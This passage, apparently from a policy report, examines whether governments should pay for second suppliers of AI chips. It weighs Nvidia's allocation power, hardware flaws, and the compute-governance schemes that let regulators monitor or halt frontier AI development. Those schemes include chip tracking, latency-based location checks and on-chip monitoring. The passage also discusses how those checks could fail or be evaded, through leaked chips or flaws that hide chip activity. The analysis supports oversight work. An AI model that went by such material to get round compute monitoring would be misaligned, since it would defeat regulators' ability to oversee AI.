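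None of these measures requires anyone to use two suppliers of AI chips. The financial rules are mostly about services, and a bank usually rents its computing from a cloud company. A cautious bank could rent from two cloud companies that both fill their data centres with Nvidia's accelerators. A regulator could close part of this gap by asking banks which chips their most important AI services run on, and how long it would take to move those services to another supplier's chips.

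American weapons law offers a model for a stronger rule. In the 1980s, Congress withheld money for the full development of a major weapon until the Secretary of Defense either presented a plan for two or more producers or certified that the Pentagon would buy too few to justify them. A similar rule for publicly funded AI computing would require a department to plan for a second supplier or explain why one was not worth the cost. The department could then avoid paying for a second supplier on small projects, where the learning curve and the cost of moving software are the strongest arguments against one. But it could also give a poor excuse every year, so an outside auditor such as the GAO would need to check its reasons.

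## Effects on the safety and control of frontier AI

A government that pays for a second chip supplier needs to know which risk it is trying to reduce. Premise 4 is that second suppliers reduce the risks that matter, but people who worry about the most capable AI disagree about which risks those are. Some fear Nvidia's power over the companies that need its chips. Others want few suppliers because governments could then more easily monitor AI development and, if necessary, stop it.

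### Who waits for chips

When customers want more chips than Nvidia can deliver, Nvidia decides who waits. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Jensen Huang has always paid close attention to how the company divides its chips among cloud customers. In a letter to Nvidia objecting to its deal for the staff and assets of Groq, another AI chip company, US senators Warren and Blumenthal complained that buyers had to wait for supplies. They feared the deal would stifle competition.

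Nvidia also invests in some of its customers. It had put $30 billion into OpenAI by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026). The investment gives Nvidia a reason to supply OpenAI before competing laboratories, though it is not evidence that OpenAI received chips out of turn. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it would make "every customer a top priority, with or without any equity stake". It cannot literally do this in a shortage, because delivering to one customer sooner makes another wait.

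Nvidia can also influence who gets chips by lending money. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's prices had driven even large cloud companies to look for alternatives while wafers and memory were about to pile up. Huang reportedly responded by financing smaller cloud companies that would buy the chips. The headline's claim that Nvidia created an artificial shortage is speculation.

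The risk here is that one supplier has power over who gets AI chips. A second supplier reduces that risk only if it has chips to spare, because a laboratory that Nvidia turns away gains little from joining a waiting list at AMD.

Nvidia's acquisitions could make a second supplier harder to establish. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share and test AI models, for almost $13 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face AI* explains the worry that Nvidia would control an important distribution channel. If the platform favoured models tuned for Nvidia's chips, for example, AMD would find it harder to win customers and hold down prices. The Justice Department is reviewing the deal while a years-long antitrust investigation of Nvidia continues (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials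 over Hugging Face acquisition*).

### A flaw in most of the world's accelerators

Chips of the same design have the same faults. When Intel found the arithmetic error in its 386, customers who needed a correct chip had to wait for Intel to supply one. A security flaw in Nvidia's accelerators could do more damage, because an attacker might use it against most large AI clusters at once.

Such flaws are common in other processors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. The paper also quotes Nvidia as saying it had no bug bounty programme, which would pay outsiders to report flaws.

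Buying from two makers would limit how many machines a single flaw could expose, though it would not make either maker's chips more secure. Of the four risks, such a flaw is closest to interrupted supply, since a company might have to shut down its accelerators until a fix arrived. A laboratory that already ran a second cluster of another maker's chips could move some work there. Theft of a model through such a flaw falls outside all four risks.

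### Why a regulator might want few suppliers

Compute governance means using control over AI chips to monitor or restrict AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that chips suit this purpose because a government can withhold a physical chip much more easily than an algorithm or a trained model, and because a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips. Both facts can help governments see who is developing AI, direct chips to some users and enforce rules.

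*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could use chips to restrain AI development if they came to think it too dangerous. They would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, and track each new chip from the factory to make sure that only those data centres received it. With few factories, inspectors know where every new chip starts. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, and calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset".

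Even a small leak of chips could matter. The five main designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. A 1 per cent leak would be 45,000 in that quarter, and Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. If total output doubled and the same fraction leaked, the loss would double.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that verification cannot physically prevent a violation, so it needs to be backed by a threat to punish companies that break the rules, such as by blocking further chip sales. That threat is weak if the company can buy chips from another supplier.

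For a regulator, then, the supplier's power over who gets chips is useful as long as the government can direct it.

### Whether oversight would survive a second supplier

Barnett's case for few suppliers is mainly about factories and their equipment, so its force depends on what kind of supplier a government adds:

| New supplier | Extra work for inspectors | Could a banned buyer turn to it? | Protection if TSMC stopped |
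|---|---|---|---|
| Second designer using TSMC | Another company's sales records | No, if the same export rules cover it | None |
| Intel or Samsung as a second foundry | A few more factories | No, if the governments involved cooperate | Substantial, once designs are ready |
| Factories in a country that refuses inspection | Tracking chips from factories they cannot enter | Yes | Substantial, for buyers that country will supply |

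Expanding AMD's or Google's role as a supplier of AI chips would leave in place most of the points where the supply can be controlled, because both companies use TSMC's factories. The OECD also reports that three companies have more than 60 per cent of the market for chip-design software.

A second foundry adds more to the inspectors' work, but it is the best protection against interrupted supply. The extra burden on oversight seems acceptable if the foundry is in a country that would cooperate. Barnett's minimum condition is that chipmaking equipment should go only to places likely to comply with later verification, and American factories run by Intel or Samsung would probably meet it. Countries that build their own chip industries to escape foreign control, as China is doing, are the greater threat to oversight.

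Two regulated suppliers might still compete for customers by offering weaker checks, unless the same rule binds both. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in late 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would be such a rule. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) applies to "any covered integrated circuit product" that leaves the United States, so it doesn't depend on who made the chip. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a mechanism for checking whether someone had diverted them. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which could give a company time to move incriminating items before the inspectors arrive.

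The strictest option in the bill is a location signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away (5 milliseconds each way). The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key so that another computer can't answer for it. AMD and Nvidia could each build this into their own chips, and the same servers could check both.

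The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, Nvidia's representatives told him they could do the tracking but put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. If there were a second large supplier, lawmakers could also ask it whether tracking is feasible, though both suppliers might prefer to avoid the expense.

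A dominant supplier may also have more influence over the officials who police it. American investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, of smuggling them into China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce Department's agents about the case in August 2025, citing a senior official's permission. The agents declined a meeting, and the senior official told them to keep working and follow the rules. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case.

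Some officials thought the contact broke procedure, but the order of events does not prove that the contact caused the transfer. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) quotes Commerce's reply that it acted "strictly by the book" and says no charges are public. In December, ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia in a smuggling investigation.

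Governments might also want chips to report how much computing they do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its calculations, memory use and power. But it cites an estimate that a full monitoring system would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Several designers could develop such systems at the same time, but inspectors would have to test each version.

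More versions would also give cheats more chances to find a weakness. Suppose that each maker's monitoring has an independent 10 per cent chance each year of developing a flaw that lets companies hide what their chips are doing. With one maker, there is a 10 per cent chance that inspectors can't reliably monitor any chips. With two, the chance that both systems fail falls to 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 19 per cent. If half of the world's chips are enough for a dangerous training run, inspectors need both monitoring systems to work, whereas a laboratory can keep working with either supplier's chips.

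A separate monitoring device beside the accelerators might reduce this problem, because one well-tested design might work with several makers' chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years.

### More chips, and faster AI

One argument for requiring second suppliers is that a single dominant firm may let technology improve too slowly. People who think AI is already advancing too fast would see slower improvement as a benefit. They also fear that cheaper chips would let laboratories train larger models sooner and bring more competitors into AI development.

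The effect depends on whether a second supplier's chips replace Nvidia's or add to them. If a foundry can package only 100 accelerators a month and AMD raises its order from 20 to 40, Nvidia's output falls from 80 to 60, and laboratories as a group get no more chips. If a government pays for new packaging lines and memory factories, AMD can get 40 while Nvidia still gets 80.

If AMD only replaces some of Nvidia's output, prices may hardly fall, because customers are still competing for the same 100 chips. The two suppliers would have more reason to cut prices in a glut, which The Information says people were discussing as a possibility for 2027.

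If competition then cut prices by a fifth, a laboratory with a fixed budget for accelerators could buy 25 per cent more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, computing power grows by 25 per cent in about two months, so the price cut would bring each level forward by about two months. Subsidised factories could have a larger effect, because they can raise output year after year. If annual output tripled each year instead of growing 2.5-fold, it would be 73 per cent higher after three years.

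Chips are also only one influence on the pace of AI progress. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

For now, the leading laboratories can grow faster than the total supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The main chip designers were shipping that much about every four months. Limiting chip production would therefore probably slow these laboratories only a little at first. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production once they use a much larger share, which could happen within a few years. A policy of adding factories would then speed up frontier AI more than it would today.

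Even a supplier that only replaces Nvidia's output can intensify competition between laboratories. If AMD sells its extra 20 accelerators to a laboratory that Nvidia would have kept waiting, that laboratory gets closer to the leader. This weakens Nvidia's power over who gets chips, but the leader may feel less able to delay a model for safety testing. Barnett sees similar pressure between countries, because one that slows down alone risks falling behind. The size of the added pressure is uncertain, since the leading laboratories already compete closely.

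### Who owns the chips

A wider choice of chips does little by itself to spread computing power among more owners. If Microsoft replaced half of its Nvidia accelerators with AMD's, Nvidia's share would fall, but Microsoft would own as much computing power as before. Five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google owns around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's holding is its own TPUs. Google's TPUs, the largest alternative to Nvidia's chips, therefore make up nearly a fifth of the total and have helped make Google the largest owner.

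OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so these companies also have power over who gets chips. Anthropic rents from Google, whose DeepMind laboratory competes with Anthropic. If Anthropic replaced its remaining Nvidia chips with Google's TPUs, it would depend less on Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI, but more on Google.

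Sitaraman and Narechania propose separating cloud computing from the AI businesses that rely on it, or making cloud companies treat all customers alike. Either rule would address the power of data-centre owners more directly than a second chip designer would. Barnett, by contrast, wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent from large data centres, because inspectors can track a few large owners more easily. That would make smaller companies more dependent on those owners.

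A second American supplier also leaves the US government's power over foreign buyers intact. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an arrangement that let Nvidia sell its H20 chip and AMD its MI308 in China if each gave the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. A Chinese company whose software ran on both chips still depended on that one arrangement. Someone who wants Washington to be able to restrain AI development can therefore support AMD as a second supplier without weakening that ability much. A foreign government that fears losing access to chips would need a supplier outside American control, and that supplier could also sell to companies that the United States was trying to cut off.
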